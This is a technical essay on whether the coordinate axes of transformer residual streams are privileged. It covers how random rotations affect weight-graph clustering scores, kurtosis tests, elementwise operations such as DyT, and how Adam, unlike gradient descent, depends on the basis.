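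A slightly denser model shows this more clearly. Let the first two writers each write to coordinates 1 and 2 with weight 1, and the other two to coordinates 3 and 4, with the readers following the same pattern. The graph then has two separate halves, so its n-cut is 0. The same R turns the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 1, 0), and (0, 0, 1, 1) into (1, 0, −1, 0). After the rotation, all eight neurons connect to coordinates 1 and 3 with strength 1, and coordinates 2 and 4 have no edges. If we drop those two coordinates, as Filan and colleagues do with disconnected neurons, every two-way split of the remaining graph has an n-cut of at least 1, by the same eigenvalue argument.

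Both versions of each matrix contain eight entries of size 1 and eight zeros, so the shuffled copies give both models the same null distribution of n-cuts. Counting the possible arrangements shows that about 99.6% of these copies are connected and so score above 0, and that all but about one in four million have a split that scores below 1. The original model passes the test easily and the rotated one fails about as badly as possible, although both compute the same function.

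The issue also arises in real models. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied this kind of score to DeiT-III, a transformer image classifier. The graph of each MLP layer has 768 stream coordinates as inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons, and the 768 coordinates again as separate output nodes. With 12 groups, the n-cut of the trained model was on average 0.27 below that of its shuffled copies, with a gap of 0.45 in the first block and 0.12 in the last. The copies varied by only about 0.002, far too little for chance to explain the gap. But the model and its copies were both measured in the standard basis, so the comparison does not show how large the gap would be in another basis.

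Zhang then pruned the model by removing, for each output unit, the weights with the smallest product of size and typical input. The gap rose to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and to 1.03 with 90% removed. At 70%, the gap was only 0.33 against copies that kept the zeros in the same positions, so most of the increase came from those positions. A rotation would replace nearly all the zeros on the stream side with small numbers. Zhang notes in an appendix that MLP neurons and attention heads are units of the model's own basis and that stream dimensions are not, but applies this to counting nodes in circuits, not to the n-cut.

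### What a random rotation does to a row of weights

A random rotation turns a weight vector of length 1 into a random point on the unit sphere. When d is large, each coordinate of such a point is close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 small wrote to a single coordinate with weight 1. After a random rotation, it would write to all 768 coordinates with weights of typical size 0.036, and the largest would usually be about 0.12. In a 768-wire version of the example above, the rotation would raise the lowest possible two-way n-cut from 0 to about 0.95, according to a rough estimate from random matrix theory.

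Engineers use this effect to compress language models. Quantization, which stores each weight in a few bits, works poorly when a few weights are much larger than the rest. *QuIP* (2023) therefore multiplies each weight matrix by a random orthogonal matrix on each side, which spreads out the large entries. Later methods instead use the random Hadamard transform, which is faster to compute. It flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates and then multiplies by a normalized Hadamard matrix.

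The reasoning in *DASHQuant* (2026) shows why the results look Gaussian. If x has length 1, each coordinate of the transformed vector, multiplied by √d, equals

a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + a_dε_d

where the ε's are random signs and each a_j² equals x_j². A sum of many such terms is close to Gaussian if none of them dominates. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) describes the transformed weights as close to Gaussian whatever the original weights were, and *QTIP* (2024) treats them as approximately independent Gaussians. This is slightly too strong for individual rows. If x has only one nonzero entry, the sum has only one term, and every transformed entry is plus or minus 1/√d, as in the four-wire example. In both cases, nothing in the sizes of the entries reveals that the neuron once used a single coordinate.

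*ICQuant* (2025) compared histograms of real weights before and after a random rotation. In matrices with extreme outliers, which were mostly in the first layers, the rotation made the distribution much narrower and close to Gaussian. Elsewhere, the weights already looked Gaussian and the rotation made little difference. The sizes of individual weights in the later layers therefore give little sign of special axes. Those layers could still contain clusters, because a histogram doesn't show where each entry sits in the matrix.

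A rotation changes the entries of each row but preserves the dot products between rows, so clusters can pass the shuffle test in almost any basis. Suppose half of a layer's neurons read along a direction u and the other half along an orthogonal direction v. After a random rotation, the entries of u and v look like noise, but some coordinates will by chance have a larger entry in u than in v. Group these coordinates with the first half of the neurons and the remaining coordinates with the second. For large d, the n-cut of this division is about 2 − √2, or 0.59, while shuffled copies score close to 1. The two groups of neurons are real and appear in every basis, but which coordinates join them depends entirely on the rotation. A gap like the one Zhang measured could arise this way, so it does not by itself show that the standard basis is special.

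### Models that separate only in another basis

A researcher given the rotated model from the four-wire example would find an n-cut of 1 and might conclude that the model has no separate parts, although multiplying the stream by Rᵀ would reveal four wires. A high n-cut in one basis is therefore weak evidence against separable structure.

Training can produce something similar in networks without a residual stream. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks learned to compute a separate function of each input while each neuron received noise that grew with its activity. The learned connections were generally modular, but not when the network was linear and only had to copy its inputs, which four parallel paths could do. The paper concludes that nonlinearity and biases are probably essential for modules to emerge.

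If the input and output bases of a single matrix can be chosen separately, some choice always splits its graph into disconnected parts. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is zero off the diagonal. Changing basis on both sides gives UᵀWV = S. In the graph of S, each input connects to at most one output, so the graph can be divided with an n-cut of 0. This works even for a matrix of pure noise, so clusters found this way are not evidence of structure in the matrix. QuIP uses the same freedom to choose bases for the opposite purpose, to make a matrix look as unstructured as possible.

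A transformer's symmetries don't generally allow a change of basis that gives each MLP neuron its own residual stream coordinate. The nonlinearity fixes the basis on the neuron side, and all matrices have to share one rotation on the stream side. Rotations also preserve angles. If one neuron reads along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), the vectors stay 45 degrees apart after any rotation, so they can't be aligned with two separate coordinates.

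A model can separate perfectly into two groups only if the residual stream space splits into two orthogonal subspaces, with each neuron reading and writing entirely within one of them. This condition does not depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the model does not change whether it holds.

Perfect separation is also a very strict requirement. The MLP neurons of GPT-2 small have 73,728 read and write vectors in total. If the subspaces have 384 dimensions each, each vector must have 384 zeros in the right basis, which makes about 28 million conditions. Choosing a 384-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space provides only 384 · 384 = 147,456 adjustable numbers, so weights without special structure will almost never separate perfectly. Trained weights do have structure, so some rotation may separate them approximately, and one can search for it.

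Graphs built from activations depend on the basis too. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) treats stream coordinates as nodes and joins those whose values are correlated across text samples, keeping each coordinate's 20 strongest links. A community-detection algorithm found between 6 and 87 groups at every depth. But rotating the stream at any depth to its principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction, leaves the graph for that depth with no edges, although the model and the text are the same.

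### If training singles out the standard basis

The best reply to the invariance argument is that training ends at one particular point on the orbit of possible rotated models, and that point may not be typical. Gong and colleagues point out that gradients and update directions can differ greatly between points with the same loss, so an optimizer may favour some of these points. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that a privileged basis emerges in practice and attributes this to the Adam optimizer. If training tends to align the coordinate axes with directions the model uses, clusters in the standard basis could contain information that clusters in a random basis lack.

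*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) notes that Gaussian initial weights have no preferred direction, so no basis can be best for Adam on average over initializations. Any meaning the axes acquire must therefore arise separately in each run. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. If that is right, coordinate 17 in one run generally has no counterpart among the coordinates of another. Each run could still have special axes of its own, but clusters of coordinates could not be matched between models by their indices.

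Defending the score requires showing more than that the standard basis is unusual in some way. The relevant comparison is between the trained model and randomly rotated copies of it, because these differ only in their axes, whereas shuffled copies differ in almost everything else as well. If the n-cut in the standard basis is far below the n-cuts of the rotated copies, the axes matter for clustering.

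Even then, the difference should not come from a handful of coordinates. Transformers often have a few outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger than the rest. These could make the basis clearly different from a random one even if hundreds of other coordinates are as arbitrary as the theory predicts. A few unusual nodes can dominate the n-cut.

The clusters would also have to predict something about the computation. One could delete the neurons in one cluster, measure which abilities get worse, and do the same with clusters from randomly rotated copies. The comparison is fair because deleting a given set of neurons has the same effect in every copy. This test is needed even when the n-cut is low. In Zhang's experiments, pruning made the weights more modular, but the sets of nodes needed to recognize each class did not become smaller or more separate.

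A score that passed all these checks would still describe the weights only in the basis that training produced. QuaRot and similar methods rotate the residual stream before compressing a model, so anyone scoring a model compressed this way would first have to recover the original axes.

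## What makes a basis privileged and how to test for one

Researchers use the phrase "privileged basis" for three different claims about a set of axes:

- Architecture: the model applies some operation along these axes that does not commute with rotation, and no adjustment of the weights can compensate for this.
- Statistics: after training, the activations or weights look different along these axes than along random directions.
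- Alignment: single axes, or small groups of them, correspond to meaningful features or to modules of the network.

A feature is a property of the input, such as sentiment or grammatical number, that the model represents by a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines a privileged basis by the model's architecture. An activation function makes some directions special, which may encourage features to line up with them but does not guarantee it. Anthropic's 2023 study of the residual stream uses the term for a statistical effect. A weight graph whose nodes are stream coordinates needs features to line up with those coordinates, because its clusters are groups of coordinates.

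An untrained MLP layer with independent Gaussian weights has the architectural property without the statistical one. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but the vector of neuron inputs, W_in x, is equally likely to point in any direction. Training doesn't always produce alignment either. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues expected the activation function to align features with MLP neurons, but found most neurons hard to interpret. The interpretable neurons were about 5% of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

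The statistics can also differ along the axes even when the features do not lie along them. Suppose a stream has 768 coordinates, three of which are huge on every token, while all features point in random directions among the other 765. The three huge coordinates distinguish this basis from a randomly rotated one. But rotating the other 765 coordinates among themselves keeps those three and gives a basis that looks much the same. This rotation changes the edges of 765 of the 768 stream nodes in the weight graph, so the clusters are still arbitrary.

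A basis can also be detectable from the weights but not from the activations. If each wire in a 768-wire version of the earlier four-wire example carries an independent Gaussian signal of the same size, the activations have the same distribution in every basis, so no statistic computed from them can identify the wires.

### Operations that act on each coordinate

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* inserts rotations between a transformer's layers and provides a useful criterion. Such a rotation changes what the model can compute only if it meets an operation that cannot absorb it. The table applies this criterion to the common operations that treat coordinates separately.

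| Operation | Where it acts | When | Can the weights absorb it? | Rotations of the stream that remain exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU in the MLP | hidden neurons | training and inference | no | all |
| Normalization gains | what a layer reads from the stream | training and inference | yes, in pre-norm models | all, after folding |
| Elementwise tanh in place of normalization | what a layer reads from the stream | training and inference | no, only its gains and offsets | reorderings and sign flips |
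| Dropout on stream coordinates | the stream or what a layer writes to it | training only | nothing to absorb at inference | all, in the finished model |
| Low-precision rounding | every stored number | training and inference | no | all, up to rounding error |

ReLU and GELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) act after the read matrix has cancelled any rotation of the stream, so they privilege neurons but not stream coordinates. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) separated the activation function's axes from the standard basis and measured how activations bunch together in planes spanned by pairs of basis vectors. After training, the activations lined up with the function's axes, not with the standard basis itself.

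An elementwise function on the stream itself would have a much larger effect on the symmetry. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalization layer with

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α is one learned number per layer, and γ and β contain a gain and an offset for each coordinate. The gains and offsets can move into the next read matrix, but the tanh can't. With α = 0.5, applying tanh to (3, 4) gives about (0.91, 0.96), and rotating this by the 2 × 2 matrix R from earlier gives (−0.23, 1.30). Rotating first and then applying tanh gives (−0.60, 0.98). No read matrix can correct this for every input. Reordering coordinates still works, and so does flipping their signs, since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), but neither changes an n-cut. The rotation argument against stream coordinates as nodes therefore fails for these models. Their coordinates are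 as well defined as MLP neurons.

DyT has been tested in large language models. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with DyT and with RMSNorm. The final losses differed by at most 0.01, and the average scores on 15 tasks were the same. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) also covers a variant that uses the error function instead of tanh. This variant also acts on each coordinate separately, so the same conclusion about privileged bases holds.

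The tanh singles out the axes more strongly when its inputs are larger. Near zero it is almost linear, with tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.0997, and multiplying every coordinate by the same constant commutes with every rotation. For larger inputs the curve flattens, so that tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. In the ordinary LayerNorm layers of a vision transformer, Zhu and colleagues found that about 99% of values fell in a nearly linear range, with the extreme values confined to a few coordinates. If a DyT model has a similar distribution, its architecture singles out those few coordinates strongly and most of the others only weakly. This does not establish whether features line up with the coordinates.

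Dropout on the stream sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero at each training step. It depends on the axes but need not favour aligning features with them. In the four-wire model, suppose only the first wire is active, with value 2. If dropout removes the first coordinate, the first reader receives 0 instead of 2, while removing any other coordinate changes nothing. In the version rotated by the Hadamard matrix, the stream is (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing any one coordinate changes each reader's input by ½. Ignoring dropout's usual rescaling, the total squared error averaged over the four possible removals is 1 in both models. But a threshold in the readers could filter out stray inputs of ½, whereas nothing could recover the first wire's value once it is set to zero. Dropout could therefore push features away from the axes. It is turned off after training, so the finished model has its full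 rotation symmetry.

Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, during both training and inference. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to 256 gives 256. Stored in a separate coordinate, the 0.5 would not be lost. According to Anthropic, Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that this favors keeping features of different sizes on different axes.

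Anthropic's experiments make it unlikely that rounding is the main cause. Besides rotating a finished model, Anthropic trained transformers from scratch with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models reached essentially the same loss as an ordinary one, even when every read and write had a different rotation. Transformers evidently don't need special axes to cope with rounding, although Anthropic calls the case "not completely airtight". The choice of axes does matter for rounding in coarser formats, which is why the earlier methods rotate a model before storing its weights in a few bits.

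### The kurtosis test

Anthropic's statistical test asks whether the entries of a stream vector look like those of a random direction. For a vector x whose entries have a mean near zero, the kurtosis is

K(x) = d · (x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴) / (x₁² + … + x_d²)²

It depends on how unevenly the vector's squared length is spread over its coordinates. If all entries have the same absolute value, K is 1, and if only one entry is nonzero, K is d. The expected value in an unprivileged basis follows in four steps:

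1. If the axes have no special role, each feature points in a random direction relative to them.
2. The coordinates of a random direction look like Gaussian samples with standard deviation 1/√d, as in the randomly rotated weight vectors of the previous section. This is because a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers is equally likely to point in any direction.
3. The stream at a given token is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature. A sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so the stream's entries look Gaussian too.
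4. For a Gaussian with variance 1, the average fourth power is 3, so K should be close to 3.

The argument does not require features. For any fixed vector, the average of K over random rotations is exactly 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.995 for Anthropic's model, where d was 1,280. After a random rotation, the model's real activations had K values almost exactly equal to 3, while the values in the standard basis were far higher.

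Anthropic computed K for each token and then averaged over tokens. Pooling the entries of all tokens first would inflate the kurtosis, because stream vectors differ in length. If half the vectors are three times as long as the others, the pooled kurtosis is about 4.9 even when every vector points in a random direction.

A kurtosis clearly above 3 shows that the basis is statistically special, but not how many coordinates are responsible. If 767 coordinates contain Gaussian values of typical size 1 and one coordinate has the value 20, K is about 92, even though the other 767 coordinates are arbitrary. If instead every coordinate carries its own feature, active on 10% of tokens with a Gaussian value, K is only about 3/0.1 = 30, even though this is the alignment that clustering needs. The two cases can be distinguished by leaving out the largest coordinates and computing K again. It falls to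 3 in the outlier case and stays far above 3 in the other.

A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis. The 768 wires with Gaussian signals have a kurtosis of about 3, but their weight graph has separate, unconnected pieces. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it less likely in practice because its researchers expect many features to be sparse (inactive on most inputs).

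### Matching coordinates to features and other models

A more direct test of alignment checks whether single coordinates match something outside the model better than randomly rotated coordinates do. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Their targets were units of other language models, brain scans of people reading the sentences given to the models, and linguistic features such as grammatical correctness or how pleasant a word is. For each target, they picked the stream coordinate that correlated most strongly with it on one set of inputs, then measured the correlation on held-out inputs. They repeated this after random rotations of the stream.

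The stored axes did slightly better than randomly rotated ones. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the stored basis and 0.25 after a random rotation, with a drop in all 12 pairs. For the brain scans, it fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. For linguistic features, the average drop ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of sensory qualities, and 9 to 12 of the 12 models showed a drop, depending on the task.

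de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It beat the stored axes in every model on every target, by a wide margin except on the brain data. One rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks at once did about as well as separate rotations. So most of the structure that single axes could capture lies along other directions, and the paper calls the stored axes "partially canonical".

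As the paper points out, whether models share an axis is a separate question from whether that axis matches a meaningful feature. Two models could share an axis that means nothing to a person, and each could have meaningful axes that the other lacks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical account of why networks trained on hard tasks become alike, gives a reason not to expect shared residual stream axes. After a change of basis, a new coordinate can be a multiple of an old one only if the corresponding row of the basis-change matrix has a single nonzero entry, and a dense matrix has no such rows.

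*Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and concluded that their stream bases are, to a first approximation, random rotations of one another. De Varda and colleagues also compared Pythia models that differed only in random seed and training data order. Their results are compatible with this conclusion, since a drop in correlation from 0.27 to 0.25 is a small departure from randomness. Before training, the stored axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, so training rather than architecture accounts for most of it.

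Tests of this kind need to guard against outlier dimensions. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation 20 times that of each of the other 767. After a random rotation, it supplies about a third of the variance of every coordinate and so weakens their correlations with anything else. The stored axes would look better than random ones even if the 767 ordinary coordinates were arbitrary. Rescaling all coordinates to equal variance before rotating prevents this.

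### Comparing a model's clusters with those of its rotated copies

For a cluster score, the corresponding test is the comparison from the previous section, between the trained model and randomly rotated copies of it. It works as follows:

1. Fold the normalization gains, and any mean subtraction, into the neighbouring weights.
2. Build the weight graph, run the clustering procedure with k groups and record the n-cut.
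3. Draw a random rotation and apply it to the whole model, as in the proof of the symmetry.
4. Build the graph of the rotated model and run the whole clustering procedure again, with the same k and the same rules for disconnected nodes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count how many rotated copies have an n-cut at or below the original's.

If training favors no particular axes, the trained model is itself a random point on its orbit, so it is equally likely to take any n-cut rank among its randomly rotated copies. With 99 copies, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest n-cut, whatever the distribution of n-cuts.

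The shuffle and rotation tests give different results on the earlier example of a layer whose neurons read along two orthogonal directions. In a random basis, the model passes the shuffle test. But its rotated copies have about the same n-cut, so the rotation test correctly detects nothing unusual about the stored axes. The 768 wires pass the rotation test easily, because their n-cut is 0 in the standard basis and around 0.95 or more in the rotated copies.

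The n-cuts of large rotated models will probably vary very little, like those of ResNet-50's shuffled copies, so the size of the gap between the original model and its rotated copies matters as well as the original's rank. A full rotation also spreads outlier dimensions over every node, which could produce a gap by itself. To test for this, one can rotate only the other coordinates, which is still an exact symmetry of the folded model, and if the gap disappears, the outliers caused it.

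Zhang compared the n-cuts for the transformer DeiT-III with those for shuffled copies, not rotated ones. The experiment closest to the rotation test is by de Varda and colleagues, but it uses activations. In one measurement, they fitted linear readouts that predict linguistic features from the stream. For every model, the readout weights were more concentrated on a few coordinates in the stored basis than in random bases. This comes closer to testing weights, but it uses the fitted readout weights rather than the model's own read matrices.

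Results on activations may not carry over to weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found that the rotation that best aligned the activations of two models was far from the one that best aligned their weights. If the weights behave like the activations, we would expect their n-cut to be slightly below those of the rotated copies and well above the lowest that any rotation could reach.

### Special directions that are not axes

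A direction can also be special because of its role in the computation, regardless of the coordinates used. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) proposes this for the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. If that token is "Paris", this vector determines the score of "Paris". Guda calls the direction a "content-defined privileged anchor" and measures the rest of the stream relative to it. In a LessWrong post, Guda says that it is a single direction and not a basis.

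The method removes this direction from the stream vectors for a set of prompts and sorts the remaining directions by how much the vectors vary along them between prompts. In ten instruction-tuned models, the group of directions with the most variation had an effective dimension of about 4 on short questions, regardless of the stream's width. Guda then applied a fixed random rotation within this group at every step while the models continued a story. This changed the first token in 64% of cases. Rotating within the next group usually took effect several tokens later, and rotating within 12 random directions first changed the output after about 23 tokens on average.

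The directions of greatest variation clearly matter for the output, but the evidence that the prediction direction organizes them is weaker. Guda reports that it lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. In streams this wide, a random direction would typically lie more than 89 degrees from any given axis, so being nearly perpendicular is not remarkable. Because the angles are so close to 90 degrees, removing the prediction direction barely changes the main directions of variation, and those found by an ordinary principal component analysis might have much the same effects on the output.

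Guda did compare the two methods on another measure, how tightly the stream vectors bunch locally in each group of directions. The ordinary analysis reproduced 80% of the difference between groups on the simplest prompts but only 46% on the most varied ones, so the anchor seems to add something. Guda has yet to compare it with other tokens as anchors, and lists this as a remaining test.

Guda's results don't depend on the stream's coordinates. Rotating a model rotates its unembedding vectors and activations together, which preserves the angles between directions and the groups they form. The results could therefore be right even in a model whose stored axes are arbitrary, so they give no reason to use stream coordinates as the nodes of a weight graph.

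## How Adam and other optimizers treat the coordinate axes

Comparing a trained transformer with its rotated copies can reveal special axes only if something in training favors them. If the normalization has no separate gain for each coordinate, the architecture treats all rotations of the residual stream alike. Gaussian initial weights also have no preferred direction. The main remaining possible cause is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients of the loss into weight changes.

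An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the initial weights rotates the weights at every later step in the same way. In a model with full rotation symmetry, such an optimizer can't favor any axes. Every rotated version of the initial weights is equally likely, and each leads to the correspondingly rotated final model, so every rotated version of the final model is equally likely too. Gradient descent is rotation-equivariant, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, isn't.

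### One training step in two bases

Let w be the weights with which a neuron reads the stream, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Gradient descent replaces w with w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. In the rotated model the weights are Rw and the gradient is Rg. To see why, consider a small change Δ to w, which changes the loss by gᵀΔ. The matching change in the rotated model is RΔ, and (Rg)ᵀ(RΔ) = gᵀΔ. The rotated model's new weights are then

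Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

which are the original model's new weights, rotated. The same holds at every later step. It also holds with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients, because the sum rotates along with its terms.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

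Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for having started at zero, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older terms lose weight in the averages, and ε is a small constant. The square, the square root and the division act on each entry separately.

Suppose the gradient g is (3, 4) and R is the 2 × 2 rotation from earlier. The squared entries of g are (9, 16). The rotated gradient is (−1.4, 4.8), with squared entries (1.96, 23.04). Rotating (9, 16) would instead give (−7.4, 16.8), which can't be a list of squares because one entry is negative. On Adam's first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so every weight moves by almost exactly η. The original model moves by −η(1, 1), which becomes −η(−0.2, 1.4) after rotation. The rotated model moves by −η(−1, 1), so the two models no longer match after one step.

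Both lists of squares add up to 25 because rotation preserves length. A version of Adam that divides every entry by one shared number, computed from the total, is therefore equivariant. Devender Singh calls this version scalar-Adam in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*.

Ordinary Adam trains the same way after a change of basis only if the change is a signed permutation. Swapping two coordinates swaps their squared gradients, and flipping a coordinate's sign leaves its squared gradient unchanged. Singh checked this on a small matrix-fitting problem by starting Adam from the same initial point in different bases. Signed permutations and random rotations moved the parameters by nearly the same distance, but the signed permutations left the fitted matrix unchanged up to rounding error, while the rotations changed it by about a third of its size. Signed permutations are also the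 only changes of basis that leave the n-cut unchanged.

Adam still depends on the axes when its steps are small. Singh used gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Adam to fill in missing entries in four satellite and aerial images, and compared the fitted matrices at the same training loss. At a learning rate of one millionth, scalar-Adam's matrices were within 0.06% of gradient descent's, while Adam's were 5% to 18% away.

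### Which update rules are equivariant

Singh also characterizes every equivariant rule that uses only the current gradient. Let G be a matrix of gradients, and let a rotation Q multiply it on the right. A rule Φ satisfies Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every Q exactly when it has the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ) G

where H can be any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of G. Each row of the update is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of G, with weights that depend only on those dot products. The result is an application of earlier work by Villar and colleagues.

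One direction of the proof follows immediately from GQ(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. For the converse, a reflection that keeps every row of G in place and flips everything perpendicular to them doesn't change G, so it can't change the update. The update therefore has no component perpendicular to the rows of G. Also, two gradient matrices with the same dot products between their rows are rotated copies of each other, so an equivariant rule must combine their rows with the same weights.

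Singh studies a product of two matrices that share an inner space, but the theorem also applies to the residual stream. All the vectors in stream space, such as each token's embedding and each neuron's read and write vectors, can be stacked as the rows of one tall matrix with d columns. Rotating the stream multiplies this matrix on the right, as the theorem requires. An equivariant update rule can therefore use the lengths of the gradient vectors and the angles between them, but not the size of a single coordinate.

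Some optimizers take the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, but they measure size differently. Such an optimizer is equivariant under rotation if rotations preserve its measure of size. Gradient descent uses ordinary length, and Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, uses the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. Rotations preserve both measures. An idealized Adam uses the largest absolute entry, which a rotation can change from 4 to 4.8 for the vector (3, 4), so it is not equivariant.

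Singh sorted nine optimizers this way and then used each to recover a known 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements. The matrix has 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, and the optimizer determines which one training finds. The table gives the distance between the recovered matrix and the true one, relative to the size of the true matrix and averaged over three runs.

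| Optimizer | How it scales the gradient | Equivariant? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | sets all nonzero singular values of the momentum to 1 | yes | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent | one learning rate | yes | 0.13 |
| Scalar-Adam | one running average shared by all entries | yes | 0.20 |
| Shampoo | multiplies it by matrices built from past gradients | yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | keeps only the sign of each averaged entry | no | 0.42 |
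| Signum | keeps only the sign of each averaged entry | no | 0.45 |
| RMSProp | a separate running average for each entry | no | 0.53 |
| Adafactor | an estimate for each entry from row and column averages | no | 0.54 |
| Adam | separate running averages for each entry | no | 0.57 |

The errors separate the two groups cleanly here, but they are only weak evidence about equivariance. Signum recovered larger matrices almost exactly when its learning rate decayed over a longer run. Shampoo, with one of its settings left untuned, did worse than Adam at four of five larger sizes. Singh also made Adam equivariant for this problem by averaging its squared gradients over each row. This closed only about 30% of the gap to scalar-Adam. The error mostly reflects how strongly an optimizer prefers low-rank solutions. Equivariance affects that preference, but so does how quickly the optimizer grows small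 singular values relative to large ones.

### Rotated twins inside attention heads

Singh tested equivariance more directly with pairs of transformers that started out computing the same function. Each model had two layers, four heads per layer and a stream of width 64, and learned to add numbers modulo 47. In one copy, Singh rotated the query and key matrices of every head by a random orthogonal matrix. Using the same matrix for both leaves the head's output unchanged. Singh then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh trained another copy whose weights differed from the original's only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷.

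Under Adam, the rotated twins' outputs differed by 0.4% at step 1, about ten thousand times the difference between the noise twins. After 1,500 steps, the product W_QᵀW_K, which determines how a head compares tokens, differed by 56% between the rotated twins. A rotation inside the head can't change this product, so the twins had learned different attention patterns, not just the same patterns in different coordinates. Their accuracies were nearly equal. With gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins' outputs still agreed to within about 0.03% at the end of training. Muon's rotated twins drifted apart by the same amount as its noise twins, which suggests that numerical instability caused the drift.

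Singh also saw the difference when averaging the weights of two twins trained on text. Even after the best possible realignment of their heads, averaging raised the loss by 0.052 nats for Adam's twins, but not at all for twins trained with the equivariant optimizers. When Adam's twins shared their first 100 training steps, the increase fell to about 0.003 nats, so the choice of axes seems to matter most very early in training.

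These experiments rotated the query-key space inside each head, not the residual stream. Twins with rotated streams would also split at step 1, because rotating the stream also mixes entries that Adam squares separately. The 56% figure doesn't transfer, since it depends on the task and on which space is rotated. A split between twins also doesn't show that features line up with the axes in either of them, because Adam could reach two different solutions whose features all point in arbitrary directions.

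### Anthropic's experiments on the stream

The evidence for the stream itself begins with outlier dimensions. Tim Dettmers reported that a few stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Anthropic looked for the same effect in a language model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280, counting any stream value above 6 in absolute value as an outlier. In a batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier.

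"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" first tests whether LayerNorm causes the outlier activations by replacing it with RMSNorm with a single learned scale, which has no preferred axes. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed. Outliers therefore don't require LayerNorm's mean subtraction or its separate gain for each coordinate.

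The second possible cause was rounding, and the models trained with fixed random rotations were the main test. In the shared-rotation model, every component reads from and writes to the stream through the same matrix R. If the stored stream is s, each component reads Rs, and a component with output a adds Rᵀa to s. Let y = Rs. Each write changes y by RRᵀa = a, so y behaves exactly like the stream of an ordinary model with the same weights. The gradients and Adam's steps are also the same. This model must therefore train like the baseline, apart from rounding and the random seed, so its matching loss is not evidence that Adam can work without the standard basis.

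The experiment is still informative about rounding, because the computer carries out the additions to the stream in the coordinates of s. If rounding in those additions had caused the outliers, they should have appeared in s. Anthropic found a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in s, but heavy tails like the baseline's in y, so the outliers follow the axes in which the layers store their weights.

In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own random rotation, so no single change of coordinates turns it back into an ordinary model. These rotations still wouldn't affect training with an equivariant optimizer, because each could be absorbed into the random initial weights of its layer. Adam, however, would update each layer in axes unrelated to any other layer's, so this model can be used to test whether Adam needs the layers to share axes.

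After about a billion tokens, the losses of all the models agreed to within noise. The outliers nearly vanished when each layer had its own axes. The stream's kurtosis was close to 3, and the layers' inputs, measured in each layer's own axes, had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in the early layers. A single layer has a small effect, and large outliers appear only when many layers use the same axes.

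Anthropic tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation they had not ruled out. None of these experiments involved training a model without Adam.

### Training without Adam, and Adam in random axes

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 models of about 130 million parameters on web text with different optimizers. The models used RMSNorm with a single scale. The average kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, keeps a separate average of squared gradients for each weight. Gradient descent gave 5.0 with momentum and 3.2 without it.

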